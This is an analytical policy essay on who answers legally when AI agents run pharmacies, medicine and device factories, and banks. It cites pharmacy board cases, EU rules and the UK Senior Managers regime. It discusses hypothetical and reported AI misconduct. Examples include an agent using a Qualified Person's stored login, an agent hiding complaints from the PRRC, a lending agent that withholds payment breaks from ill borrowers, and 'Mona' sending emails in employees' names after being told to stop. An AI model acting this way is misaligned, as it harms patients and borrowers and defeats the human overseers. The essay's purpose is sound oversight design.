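|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and entry | Software receives the order; technicians enter data | Taking phoned orders for controlled drugs; verifying technicians' entries | Number of technicians and their other duties |
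| Review | Software flags interactions and unusual doses | Interpreting the order and reviewing the patient's medicines | Time per prescription; perhaps which warnings appear |
| Choice of product | Software shows what is in stock | Selecting the product | Suppliers and stock |
| Counting and labelling | Robots or technicians do nearly all of it | Verifying the result | Purchase and repair of machines |
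| Final check | Barcode scanners catch some wrong products | The whole check | Daily targets |
| Advice | Software prints a leaflet | Telling the patient what matters | Staff at the counter and length of the queue |
| Handover | Any assistant can do it | Nothing, once the pharmacist has checked and advised | Opening hours |

Texas lets technicians do only "nonjudgmental technical duties" and keeps judgement for pharmacists. This division made sense when machines could count but not reason. A current AI model can read a patient's record and explain why an antibiotic is risky for that patient, so the law now reserves for pharmacists some steps that software could at least attempt. An owner would need a change in the law to automate the pharmacist's review completely, however good the software was.

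The last column needs no such change. A pharmacist who handles 300 prescriptions in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, including the review, the final check, the advice and any phone calls. If an AI manager raised the target to 400, the pharmacist would have 90 seconds. The woman on warfarin would then be more likely to leave without the warning, even though the AI had performed none of the reserved steps.

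Texas gives the pharmacist-in-charge some control over machines. If a pharmacy uses an automated dispensing system, the pharmacist-in-charge must inspect the drugs in it at least monthly, make sure that staff stock it accurately, and assign or withdraw "personnel access". The drafters were thinking of human staff, but if the rule also covers an AI agent that operates the machine, the pharmacist could shut the agent out, and so stop part of the business, without asking the owner.

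### When the pharmacist watches by video

Telepharmacy is the best available test of what happens when the pharmacist is off site. A technician works in a small shop, often in a town that would otherwise have no pharmacy. A pharmacist at another site checks the prescription and the product through a camera, then advises the patient by video.

North Dakota adopted the arrangement early. *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates than traditional community pharmacies?* (Friesner and colleagues, 2011) compared 14 remote sites there with 8 ordinary pharmacies over 45 months. Staff reported their own mistakes, both those they caught in time and those that patients discovered. The remote sites reported 631 mistakes in 47,078 prescriptions (1.3 per cent), compared with 1,002 in 123,346 (0.8 per cent) at the ordinary pharmacies.

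Most of these mistakes were caught before the medicine left the pharmacy. Patients discovered 78 at the remote sites, about one in every 600 prescriptions, and 115 at the ordinary pharmacies, about one in 1,070. The remote sites look somewhat worse, but the study cannot show that distance was the cause, because the sites were not assigned at random and conscientious staff will report more mistakes than careless staff.

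Self-reports also miss many mistakes. Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) sent observers to inspect finished prescriptions in 50 US pharmacies and found mistakes in 1.7 per cent of them, most of them minor. That is many times the rate that patients in North Dakota discovered. A difference between two sets of self-reports could easily come from differences in reporting. Pathak and colleagues (2020) compared a different outcome, the quality of medicine use, at telepharmacies and traditional pharmacies in rural areas. They found broadly similar results, including in whether patients kept taking drugs such as statins.

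These studies give some support for letting a pharmacist check prescriptions remotely. They give much less support for removing the check, because a pharmacist still looked at each prescription. The pharmacists also covered only a few remote sites, and legislators have deliberately kept the number small. *Section 4131* (2025) of the California Business and Professions Code allows a supervising pharmacy to serve only one remote site, normally within 150 miles by road. If an AI manager gave one pharmacist twenty cameras to watch, the arrangement would be well outside what the North Dakota study tested.

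### When the company decides how many people work

American pharmacists have argued with chains about staffing for years, and conditions at a CVS pharmacy in Canton, Ohio, show why. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Order of the State Board of Pharmacy* (2024) describes what inspectors found there on 13 September 2021. One pharmacist was answering the phone and verifying prescriptions while two colleagues served a drive-through line of about ten cars. The staff took about 20 minutes to notice the inspectors. The system showed 960 prescriptions waiting to be filled, some nearly two weeks old, and medicines were on the floor.

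The staff had already asked their district leaders to close the shop temporarily so they could catch up and clean, but the leaders refused. The staff also asked for another pharmacist and a technician to help after hours, and the company said it had nobody to send. They had even needed approval to pull down a shutter inside the shop.

A week later the queue had shrunk to fewer than 300 prescriptions, but by 29 October it had grown to nearly 2,300. Everyone who worked at the shop during the September inspection had left.

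CVS had a partial defence. Seven people had left the pharmacy within a short time during the pandemic, and the district leader told the board's agent that he had asked other districts for help and was hiring six technicians. An expert for CVS blamed a shortage of available workers. The board found this unpersuasive and called management's response "wholly inadequate". A labour shortage can explain why no extra pharmacist came, but not why CVS kept the pharmacy open against the advice of the people working there.

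The Ohio Board of Pharmacy nevertheless addressed its *Amended Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2023) to both the shop and the pharmacist then listed as its responsible person, and the charges included breaches of the responsible-person rule. The board's order put the shop's licence on probation for at least three years, and Cleveland Scene reports a fine of $250,000. The shop bore the penalties, which seems right because a pharmacist who needs permission to lower a shutter is not really in charge.

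Later that month CVS settled cases involving 22 other Ohio pharmacies without admitting or denying the allegations. Its agreement with the Ohio Board of Pharmacy required it to pay $1.25 million, plus $250,000 for extra monitoring, and put eight shops on probation. The $1.5 million total averaged about $4,300 for each of the roughly 350 pharmacies CVS owned in Ohio, less than two weeks' pay for a typical pharmacist. Probation was probably the greater threat, because a shop that broke the rules again could lose its licence.

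### Laws that give the pharmacist a say

Ohio now requires pharmacies to have a process for requesting more staff. The pharmacist sends a written request to a supervisor, and the pharmacy keeps a copy for three years, according to the Ohio Administrative Code's *Requests for additional staff and reports of staffing concerns*. The company doesn't have to agree, but an inspector can later read the request to see what the company had been told and when.

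California goes further by requiring the pharmacist-in-charge to make staffing decisions to prevent fatigue and distraction. A 2023 law, AB 1286, permitted these decisions, and AB 1503 made them mandatory from January 2026, so a pharmacist-in-charge can tell an employer that the law requires them. The pharmacist-in-charge also decides how many technicians each pharmacist supervises, up to three. A licence holder who undermines these decisions commits unprofessional conduct.

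AB 1286 also requires the pharmacist to notify the store's management if conditions put patients or staff at immediate risk of serious harm. Management must then act, and if the danger remains after 24 hours, the pharmacist must make sure the board is told. Pharmacists-in-charge also have a personal incentive to report, because if the board later disciplines them, it must count their reports of other people's violations in their favour. Another California law bars large chains from setting quotas for the work of individual pharmacists and technicians.

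### Would these powers work against an AI manager?

Letting staff go to the regulator would probably work best, because it does not depend on the manager. If the staff in Canton had been dealing with an AI agent, it might have sent a sympathetic reply within seconds and still refused to close the shop. Under California's rule, they could have gone to the board the next day regardless of the reply.

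The right to set staffing levels is easier to undermine. An AI manager that controls the rota could move a technician to another shop before the pharmacist-in-charge wakes up, leaving the pharmacy short-staffed even though the pharmacist had the legal right to decide. Instructing the agent to respect the pharmacist's decisions might not be enough, since Mona kept writing to officials in employees' names after Andon Labs told it to stop. A safer design would let the pharmacist-in-charge set a minimum staffing level that the rota software prevents the agent from changing.

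If a chain replaced its district leaders with an AI agent, boards would also lose someone to discipline. CVS's district leaders in Canton were pharmacists themselves, and in California a pharmacist who overrules a colleague now risks their own licence. An AI agent has no licence, so although the board could still act against the shop's, there might be no human to discipline for choosing to keep an unsafe shop open.

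The ban on quotas would be difficult to enforce against an AI agent. A human manager who wants 400 prescriptions a day has to tell somebody, and a pharmacist who gets the email can forward it to the board. An AI agent could simply give slower pharmacists fewer shifts, without anyone having set a number or intended a punishment. The rules against retaliation would be hard to enforce for the same reason. A pharmacist who lost hours after complaining would have to show that the two were connected, and the agent's own explanation would be poor evidence.

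AI managers could also make some disputes easier to settle. The Ohio board had to reconstruct phone calls and conversations from what people told its inspectors. An AI manager's messages and rota changes can all be logged, and a board could require the owner to keep the log. An AI manager also has no bonus tied to quarterly sales, although the owner may give it a target with the same effect.

British regulators have only begun to consider such questions. In September 2026, the GPhC and other health regulators promised to develop joint principles on how professionals use AI (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*). Those principles may help a pharmacist who uses an AI system to check for drug interactions, but taking orders from an AI system raises a different problem.

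Only pharmacists may perform the final check, so if every pharmacist in a shop refuses to continue, the shop cannot lawfully dispense anything new, whatever its manager wants. The baristas in Stockholm had no such power. When pharmacists refuse, patients are the first to be harmed. The pharmacy in Canton stayed open while its staff left, and it tried to fill the most urgent prescriptions, such as antibiotics and painkillers, before others.

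## What do the named persons for medicines and medical devices answer for?

In the EU, a Qualified Person must certify each batch of tablets, which may run to several hundred thousand, before it can lawfully go on sale. Pharmacists rely on that certification when they assume that the tablets contain what the label lists. EU law also requires manufacturers of medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers, to name a human expert as the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC), but the PRRC doesn't have to sign for each shipment.

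### Who can certify a medicine

Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council (2001), the EU's main law on medicines, requires a manufacturer to have a Qualified Person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". The Qualified Person may be an employee or a contractor. An owner with the right qualifications may also take the post, so one pharmacist could own a factory, certify its batches and leave the rest of the management to an AI agent.

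Candidates need a university degree, normally lasting at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover a set list of subjects, including microbiology and toxicology. They also need two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less if their degree was longer.

A new directive will eventually replace the 2001 Directive, which applies until then. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reported the Parliament's approval in November. The European Commission's original draft of the new directive kept the Qualified Person.

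### What the signature covers

Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), staff first check how the factory made and tested the batch. The Qualified Person then certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. The warehouse may move the batch into saleable stock only after certification. Until then it stays in quarantine, either in a separate area or blocked in the stock-control software.

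The Qualified Person can delegate nearly all of the checking. They must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence covers the certification, that the batch meets any extra national rules, and that the certification goes into a register, which inspectors can ask to see for at least five years. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that the annex lists 21 further responsibilities, such as knowing where the ingredients came from and making sure that somebody has audited the sites involved, and that the Qualified Person can delegate the work behind all of them.

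Qualified Persons have to delegate, because one factory may make an active ingredient in India, another may press the tablets in Portugal and a third may pack them in Poland, and nobody can watch all three. The Qualified Person relies on audits and on each site's quality system, but must have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded" and detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility. A Qualified Person who signs without any idea of how the Portuguese site cleans its machines has failed in this duty, even if the tablets are perfect.

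Member states enforce the duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. A suspended contractor could lose every client at once. A factory with only one Qualified Person would have to stop releasing medicines until it found another, so its owner also has a reason to care about the suspension.

Once a medicine is on sale, the company that holds its marketing authorisation needs another named human, the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (monitoring drug safety). This person must live and work in the EU. They set up and maintain the system that collects reports of side effects, and they answer for that whole system but do not certify batches. The company gives regulators the person's name and contact details, and under EU guidance, regulators should be able to reach the person at any hour.

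### Could an AI prepare the batch and leave only the signature?

Suppose a factory run by an AI agent has made 300,000 blood-pressure tablets. The batch record contains weights, temperatures, cleaning logs, laboratory results and suppliers' certificates, along with explanations of anything unexpected, such as a mixer that stopped for 20 minutes. The agent reads all of this, writes a one-page summary and recommends release. The Qualified Person reads the summary and signs.

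Annex 16 allows delegation to trained personnel or third parties, and an AI agent is neither. The manufacturer would probably reply that the agent is part of its quality system, on which the Qualified Person may rely. That is a fair argument, since laboratories already trust software to calculate results, but the Qualified Person would still need grounds for relying on this agent. Suppliers are audited and weighing scales are regularly calibrated. For an agent, the grounds could be a long series of batches in which people also read the full record and reached the same conclusions. That evidence would lose much of its value if the owner switched to another model, as Andon Labs did at its café.

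A Qualified Person could also compare the agent's summary with the original records. If a record has 1,000 entries and the agent has misreported 20 of them, a random check of 20 entries has about a one in three chance of finding at least one error, and a check of 100 has a nearly 90 per cent chance. But if the agent has left out a single failed test, a random check of 100 entries has only a one in ten chance of finding it. Because random checks can expose a careless agent but will usually miss a single important omission, the Qualified Person would do better to read every laboratory result and every unexpected event in the original records, and to sample the rest.

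Unexpected events need the most judgement. Annex 16 lets the Qualified Person certify a batch despite an unforeseen departure from the normal process if the product still meets its specifications and somebody has assessed the possible effects. If a mixer stops unexpectedly, for example, somebody has to decide whether the powder could have separated. If an AI agent writes that assessment and the Qualified Person has no time to question it, the agent has in practice made the decision.

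The agent could not lawfully sign. Since 2011, Annex 11 of the same guide, which covers computer systems, has required release software to let only Qualified Persons certify a batch and to record who did so. The software cannot enforce this if the agent has access to a Qualified Person's login, because an agent with a stored password could issue a certificate in that person's name, much as Mona sent emails in employees' names.

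An honest Qualified Person who refuses to sign has more power than anyone at Andon Café had, because the tablets stay in quarantine however much the delay costs. However, the owner, or an agent with a hiring budget, could dismiss them and look for a contractor who asks fewer questions. The Directive does not protect the Qualified Person from dismissal, though it requires the manufacturer to provide the facilities they need and to tell the regulator at once if it replaces them unexpectedly. The replacement would need the same qualifications and face the same risk of suspension, and a regulator who hears of two sudden departures in a year has good reason to visit.

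### The EU's draft rules on AI in medicine factories

European regulators have drafted another annex, on AI, that would prevent a language model from preparing the file in this way. They published it for consultation in July 2025 with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that are static (they do not learn while in use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

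A camera system that rejects cracked tablets could qualify if its makers had frozen the model and it always classified the same photograph the same way. A large language model can give different answers to the same question, and the draft explicitly excludes such models from critical uses. It allows them elsewhere if a trained person is responsible for checking that their output is suitable. Summarising a batch record for release would almost certainly count as critical. An agent could still run the canteen and probably the sales department. Choosing an ingredient supplier is harder to classify because it looks like a commercial decision but affects quality.

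The draft also sets useful rules for the systems it permits. A new model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory has to know how often its human inspectors miss a cracked tablet before it can replace them. Where appropriate, the system should record which features of the input led to a decision, and should mark a case as undecided when its confidence is very low.

If a firm tests a model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, the draft would require it to monitor that human's training and "consistent performance", as for any manual task, and to keep records of the reviews. In the most critical cases, the human might have to check every output. A firm could meet the monitoring duty by occasionally inserting a file with a known error and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. Few other rules about human oversight of AI treat the overseer as a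 part of the system that can fail, although approving without checking is a well-known problem.

The ban on language models may be dropped from the final text. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed ruling out particular technologies. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is and what the model is for. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, on a meeting that began on 30 June 2026, confirms that replies suggested support for allowing generative AI and that the agency was still considering how to respond. Minutes published by EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The final text will also matter outside Europe, because regulators expect factories that export to the EU to follow its GMP rules (PharmTech,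 2026).

The critics are right that a deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time, and that a language model that varies its wording may still be right more often. But an inspector who reruns a deterministic model on last year's data will get last year's answer, which makes it much easier to find out why a bad batch got through. A regulator that drops the ban should at least require the factory to keep the exact model, the input and the output for each batch. Protection would then depend mostly on the Qualified Person's reading of the file.

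### What a PRRC must know and do

Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation created the role of person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). The main guide to the role is *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023). It is not binding, but it comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is chaired by the European Commission and whose members represent the national authorities that enforce the Regulation.

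A PRRC needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. MDCG wants the experience to be substantial and recent, and does not count time spent only handling paperwork or shadowing a colleague. Even so, a law graduate with little more than a year in the field could be the PRRC for a pacemaker, though that record would not qualify anyone to certify a batch of aspirin.

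The PRRC must ensure that:

- the manufacturer checks its devices under its quality system before releasing them;
- the technical documentation and the declaration that the device meets EU law exist and are up to date;
- the manufacturer monitors its devices after sale;
- it reports serious incidents and safety-related actions such as recalls;
- devices for clinical studies have the required signed statement about their safety.

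For most duties on the list, the PRRC is responsible for ensuring that someone else has done a job. MDCG suggests that the PRRC audit or sample the files, and warns that having a document does not prove compliance. The manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the device complies with the law. A PRRC who thinks a pacemaker is unsafe may be able to stop its release if the firm's quality system allows it, but the Regulation does not give the PRRC a veto. It also sets no personal penalty for the PRRC and leaves penalties to the member states.

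A complete file can prove little, as a scandal that helped bring about the present Regulation showed. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Staff had hidden the evidence from outside auditors and shown them records of an approved gel. Someone had to inspect the barrels of silicone to find the fraud, because a PRRC who read only the records would have found nothing wrong. An AI agent could produce equally tidy records much faster.

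The PRRC is better protected against retaliation than the Qualified Person. The Regulation forbids a manufacturer to disadvantage a PRRC for doing the job properly, and MDCG gives dismissal as an example. The protection covers outsiders as well as employees, though an outsider whose client lets a contract lapse without explanation would struggle to prove the reason.

### An outside person, "permanently and continuously" available

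Most manufacturers with 50 or more staff must employ their person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). A manufacturer with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets may instead use an outsider who is "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The exception covers a large part of the industry. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies. About 90 per cent are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 staff.

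MDCG expects a contract that sets out the outsider's qualifications and how they will stay available. The outsider must be able to do the work and react in time, but does not have to be on call 24 hours a day. If the manufacturer is in the EU, the outsider should be too.

The Regulation requires a manufacturer to report a serious threat to public health within two days of learning about it, and a death within ten. A consultant who can't be reached for a week and hasn't arranged cover could therefore miss the two-day deadline.

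The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *New guidance under the EU MDR* that the first version of MDCG's guidance, published in 2019, did not settle whether one PRRC could serve several manufacturers. The 2023 revision does not limit how many clients an outside PRRC can have. A consultant with 40 clients and 1,700 working hours a year could give each client about 42 hours, or roughly one working week. That might be enough for a firm that sells one kind of bandage, but it would not be enough for one whose AI agent changes suppliers, rewrites instructions and answers complaints every day.

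MDCG prohibits some sharing of PRRCs. Companies in the same group each need their own PRRC if each is legally a manufacturer. A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, and the two cannot use the same PRRC. If the manufacturer is small, the two PRRCs also cannot come from the same consultancy, because the representative is meant to provide a second check. An AI-run company in California that sold thermometers in Germany would therefore need at least two human experts who did not work for each other.

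### What an agent could keep from the PRRC

An AI-run device maker could comply with much of this while giving its PRRC very little information. Suppose a company with twelve staff sells a home blood-pressure monitor and uses an AI agent to sort customer complaints. Three people report readings that were far too low. The agent classifies all three as user error, and its monthly report to the outside PRRC lists no serious incidents. The PRRC then signs off the complaints system, unaware that it has missed a problem it was meant to catch.

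The guidance is weak on this point. MDCG expects the manufacturer to give the PRRC all necessary information, but lets the manufacturer decide which processes are relevant to the PRRC. In an AI-run business, the agent would often make that choice. MDCG also advises a PRRC who cannot meet their obligations to inform the manufacturer, which here might mean messaging the agent. California pharmacists can at least report an urgent danger to the state pharmacy board. A careful PRRC would insist on reading complaints directly and having a human director's phone number.

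The Qualified Person may also be given selective information but can do more about it than the PRRC can. If the agent withholds a laboratory result, the Qualified Person can leave the batch in quarantine until the result arrives. A PRRC who gets no reply has to persuade somebody to act while the monitors stay on sale.

### Cosmetics, where the responsible person may be a company

The "responsible person" in EU cosmetics law is normally the manufacturer or importer, though either can appoint another business. The responsible person keeps a file on each product, submits its details to an EU database and withdraws it if it proves unsafe. The packaging shows the responsible person's name and address.

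The law requires one qualified human, a safety assessor with a degree in pharmacy, toxicology, medicine or a similar subject, who must sign a safety report before a product goes on sale. The assessor may be a freelancer and has no continuing duty to monitor the factory. An AI agent could therefore run a shampoo brand by ordering from a contract manufacturer, paying an assessor for each new product and paying another company to act as the responsible person.

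| | Qualified Person | PRRC | Cosmetics responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A human | A human, whom the manufacturer registers in an EU database | A company is enough |
| Qualification | Science degree and up to two years of testing medicines | Degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | None, but a qualified assessor signs each safety report |
| Presence | Permanently at the manufacturer's disposal | Employee, or an available outsider for small firms | An address in the EU |
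| Power to stop the activity | No batch goes on sale without certification | Depends on the firm's own procedures | The company withdraws its own products |
| Personal sanction | Suspension and professional discipline | Depends on national law | Falls on the company, if a company holds the role |

### Plans to loosen the rules on the PRRC

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the detailed qualification requirements for PRRCs. Smaller firms that use an outsider would still need the person to be "available", but no longer permanently and continuously. The Commission calls the present requirements "overly prescriptive" and says that dropping them would lower compliance costs.

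The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the original, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a single text, so the present rules on the PRRC still apply.

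The arguments for the change are mostly about money and supply. A Commission evaluation found that the device rules had improved safety, but often at disproportionate cost, and that some specialised devices had become harder to obtain. The Commission estimates that all its simplifications together would save more than €3 billion a year. It did no formal impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted measures with no real alternative. The industry association MedTech Europe strongly supports simplification in *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). One can also reasonably argue that a degree in law or engineering is a poor test of whether someone understands a particular device.

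BEUC's *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation, asks instead for a permanently available PRRC whatever the company's size. A small firm's faulty monitor can mislead a patient as badly as a large firm's. BEUC also wants inspectors to be able to make unannounced visits without a specific suspicion, which would help uncover fraud that a file conceals.

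The change to the availability requirement might make little difference to a well-run firm, since MDCG already accepts that an outside PRRC need not be on call around the clock. It would matter more to a regulator dealing with a consultant who has 40 clients, because the words "permanently and continuously" are the best legal ground for objecting to that arrangement. Removing the detailed qualification requirements would also make it harder for the regulator to show that a manufacturer had chosen somebody unsuitable. An AI-run company that wanted an undemanding PRRC would have more people to choose from.

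The Commission also proposes fewer outside checks on low- and medium-risk devices. For many of these, the private bodies that certify devices would examine the documents for one representative product, and look at others only if monitoring of devices already on sale pointed to a possible problem. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks and weakening safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable because more depends on the person inside the firm when outsiders examine fewer files. The Commission proposes to relax the qualifications required of that person in the same law.

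## Who answers in a financial firm when its AI acts alone?

UK law sets out when a regulator may fine a bank's senior manager for something the bank did, whereas the EU leaves the punishment of a PRRC to its member states. The UK rules are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applies to most UK financial firms. The main test is whether the manager did enough to prevent the breach, which is hard to apply to an AI agent that changes its own methods.

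### Why Britain attached duties to individual bankers

In the 2008 crisis the British government rescued the bank RBS and helped Lloyds take over HBOS, which was close to collapse. Regulators later fined only one executive from RBS or HBOS, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at HBOS. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. It recommended deciding in advance who was responsible for what.

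The Senior Managers & Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Parliament wrote much of the detail into statute because confidence in the regulators was low after the financial crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026).

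Senior managers include chief executives, finance directors, heads of risk and money laundering reporting officers. Certified staff, such as investment advisers, rank below them and have jobs that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm itself must check every year that these staff are fit for their work. Basic conduct rules cover nearly everyone else, apart from ancillary staff such as caterers.

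A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager. The FCA shares this work with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and finances, but do not require a particular degree. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business that the candidate will answer for, so if many borrowers default, the regulator can look up who was in charge of the loans.

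No rule requires any of these statements to mention AI. In a large bank, the chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the head of lending for loans. Unless their statements specify which of them is responsible for an AI lending agent, each can claim that the other is.

### When a senior manager is liable

Under the "duty of responsibility" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if it proves three things:

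1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament's first version, passed in 2013, would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably. A later Act moved the burden of proof to the regulator before that version took effect.

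The FCA's guidance on the third step compares the manager with a competent person in the same job at the same time, without hindsight. The FCA considers how complex the business was, what the manager knew or should have known, and how they responded to earlier problems. Managers may delegate, but a separate conduct rule requires them to choose "an appropriate person" and oversee the work. An AI agent is not a person in law, so on a literal reading, a manager who gives an agent a task has not delegated the task and is still doing it, using the agent as a tool.

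### A lending agent that changes its methods

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to collect late payments on personal loans. FCA rules require lenders to show forbearance to borrowers in difficulty, and under this bank's policy that can mean a payment break. The agent follows the policy in tests, but its goal is to reduce arrears. After two months of live work, it finds that borrowers who mention an illness pay sooner if it offers no break until they have asked twice. Without being told to, it starts making all borrowers who mention an illness ask twice.

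The first two steps are easy to prove. The bank has broken the forbearance rule and has probably discriminated against disabled borrowers. Reed and colleagues conclude from the FCA's published approach to AI that the regulator would be unlikely to accept the agent's autonomy as a defence. The head of lending's statement covers arrears, so the case depends on whether they took reasonable steps.

Before launch, a careful head of lending would have checked what the agent could change by itself. The bank could have put the rules on payment breaks into separate software, leaving the agent to choose its words but not who qualified. The tests should have included borrowers who were ill or confused, and run long enough for the agent to learn from its results. FCA outsourcing rules already require firms to make suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, so the supplier's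 contract should cover new versions of the model. The bank would also have needed people ready to take over the calls, because a manager with no replacement for the agent will hesitate to switch it off.

Once the agent is running, the manager has to choose checks that could detect a change in how it treats borrowers. Suppose 4,000 borrowers contact the agent each month and 3 per cent, or 120, mention an illness. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about three of them, too few to reveal a pattern. A count of the payment breaks granted to all 120 might show a fall from 72 one month to 24 the next. The FCA already expects firms to monitor how vulnerable customers fare, so a manager who ordered only the random sample would struggle to call that reasonable.

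The first warning might be a complaint from a borrower's sister that her brother had to ask twice for a payment break from his hospital bed. After that, the manager's position is much weaker, because the duty also covers continuing breaches. The manager should take the agent off arrears work that day and keep its logs. The bank must then find and compensate the other affected borrowers and tell the FCA. Asking the agent why it had refused the break and forwarding its answer to the sister would be a poor response.

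A head of lending who had done all this and still missed the change for three weeks would probably face no penalty. The bank would compensate the borrowers, but no individual would be held responsible. That is fair if such surprises are rare. If agents produce them every month, the result will often be the same as before the regime, when banks paid and managers avoided penalties because they had not known.

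### Whom the regulators have punished

The closest precedent for an AI case is the bank TSB's failed computer migration in April 2018, when it moved its customers to a new platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group. Many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on Sabis's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that its agent is safe would be in a similar position.

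Regulators have imposed few other penalties. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, which had lent heavily to businesses linked to its owner. All three cases rested on the conduct rules for individuals, so they did not test the duty of responsibility.

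In roughly the regime's first five years, the FCA opened more than 30 investigations into senior managers but issued only one fine, Staley's, according to figures the consultancy Bovill obtained under freedom of information law. Managers may have behaved better because they feared punishment, or the regulators may have found cases too hard to prove, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. An investigation can damage a career even without a fine. Fines on managers are small compared with those on firms. Abarca's was about one six-hundredth of TSB's.

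### Has the regime changed behaviour?

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020 by surveying firms and interviewing people who worked under it. About 95 per cent of the firms said it had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and few would admit to it that their managers had ignored the rules. The survey also measured opinions rather than complaints, losses or misconduct.

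The PRA had no comparison group either, although the regime's staggered introduction would have provided one. Banks joined in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other firms in 2019. Researchers could have compared changes in misconduct at banks with changes at firms that the regime did not yet cover. This would have been better evidence than a survey of opinions, even though banks differ from insurers in many ways.

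The law firm DAC Beachcroft calls the regime "widely hailed as a success" and notes that other countries have copied it. The 58 responses to HM Treasury's consultation were less favourable about certification. Large firms described making thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. Several firms also reported that the prospect of personal accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly the United States. Those candidates evidently took accountability seriously, but this does not show that the people who accepted the jobs managed their banks better.

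### Is the existing duty enough for AI?

In its January 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what would happen. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how it would hold senior managers to account for harm caused by AI, and how much assurance managers would need about the systems they used. It also recommended stress tests designed for AI. The committee did not propose replacing the managers' existing duty, but thought they needed to know what it required.

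The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA published his report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, in July 2026. It drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and on submissions from firms and consumer groups. According to the report, one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

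According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), the Mills Review found that the overall framework "remains sound" because its principles were designed to adapt to new ways of doing business. There will be no separate AI rulebook. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the senior managers regime to stay the same, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI and an FCA publication on good and poor practice later in the year.

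The Review expresses less confidence about agents that act alone. *Mills Review findings*, by Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, explains that the Review sorts human involvement into five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The regime works well in the first three roles, but less well when the human only approves what the AI proposes or observes what it has done, because meaningful human control is then hard to demonstrate. The people watching the lending agent were observers. No firm that responded wanted a different model of accountability, though, and the Review recommends clearer guidance on reasonable steps.

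Reed and colleagues have doubts about relying on human foresight and are less confident that guidance will be enough. They quote the Review's own warning of "a potential gap" between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible.

Everybody in this dispute agrees that the firm should be responsible, but they disagree about whether the "reasonable steps" standard can still identify an individual who deserves blame. In the lending example it often could. A manager who let the agent decide who qualified for a payment break made a poor choice, even if they couldn't have predicted how it would use that power. The standard also rises with experience, because once the FCA has published one case of an agent withholding payment breaks, every head of lending in the country will have been warned.

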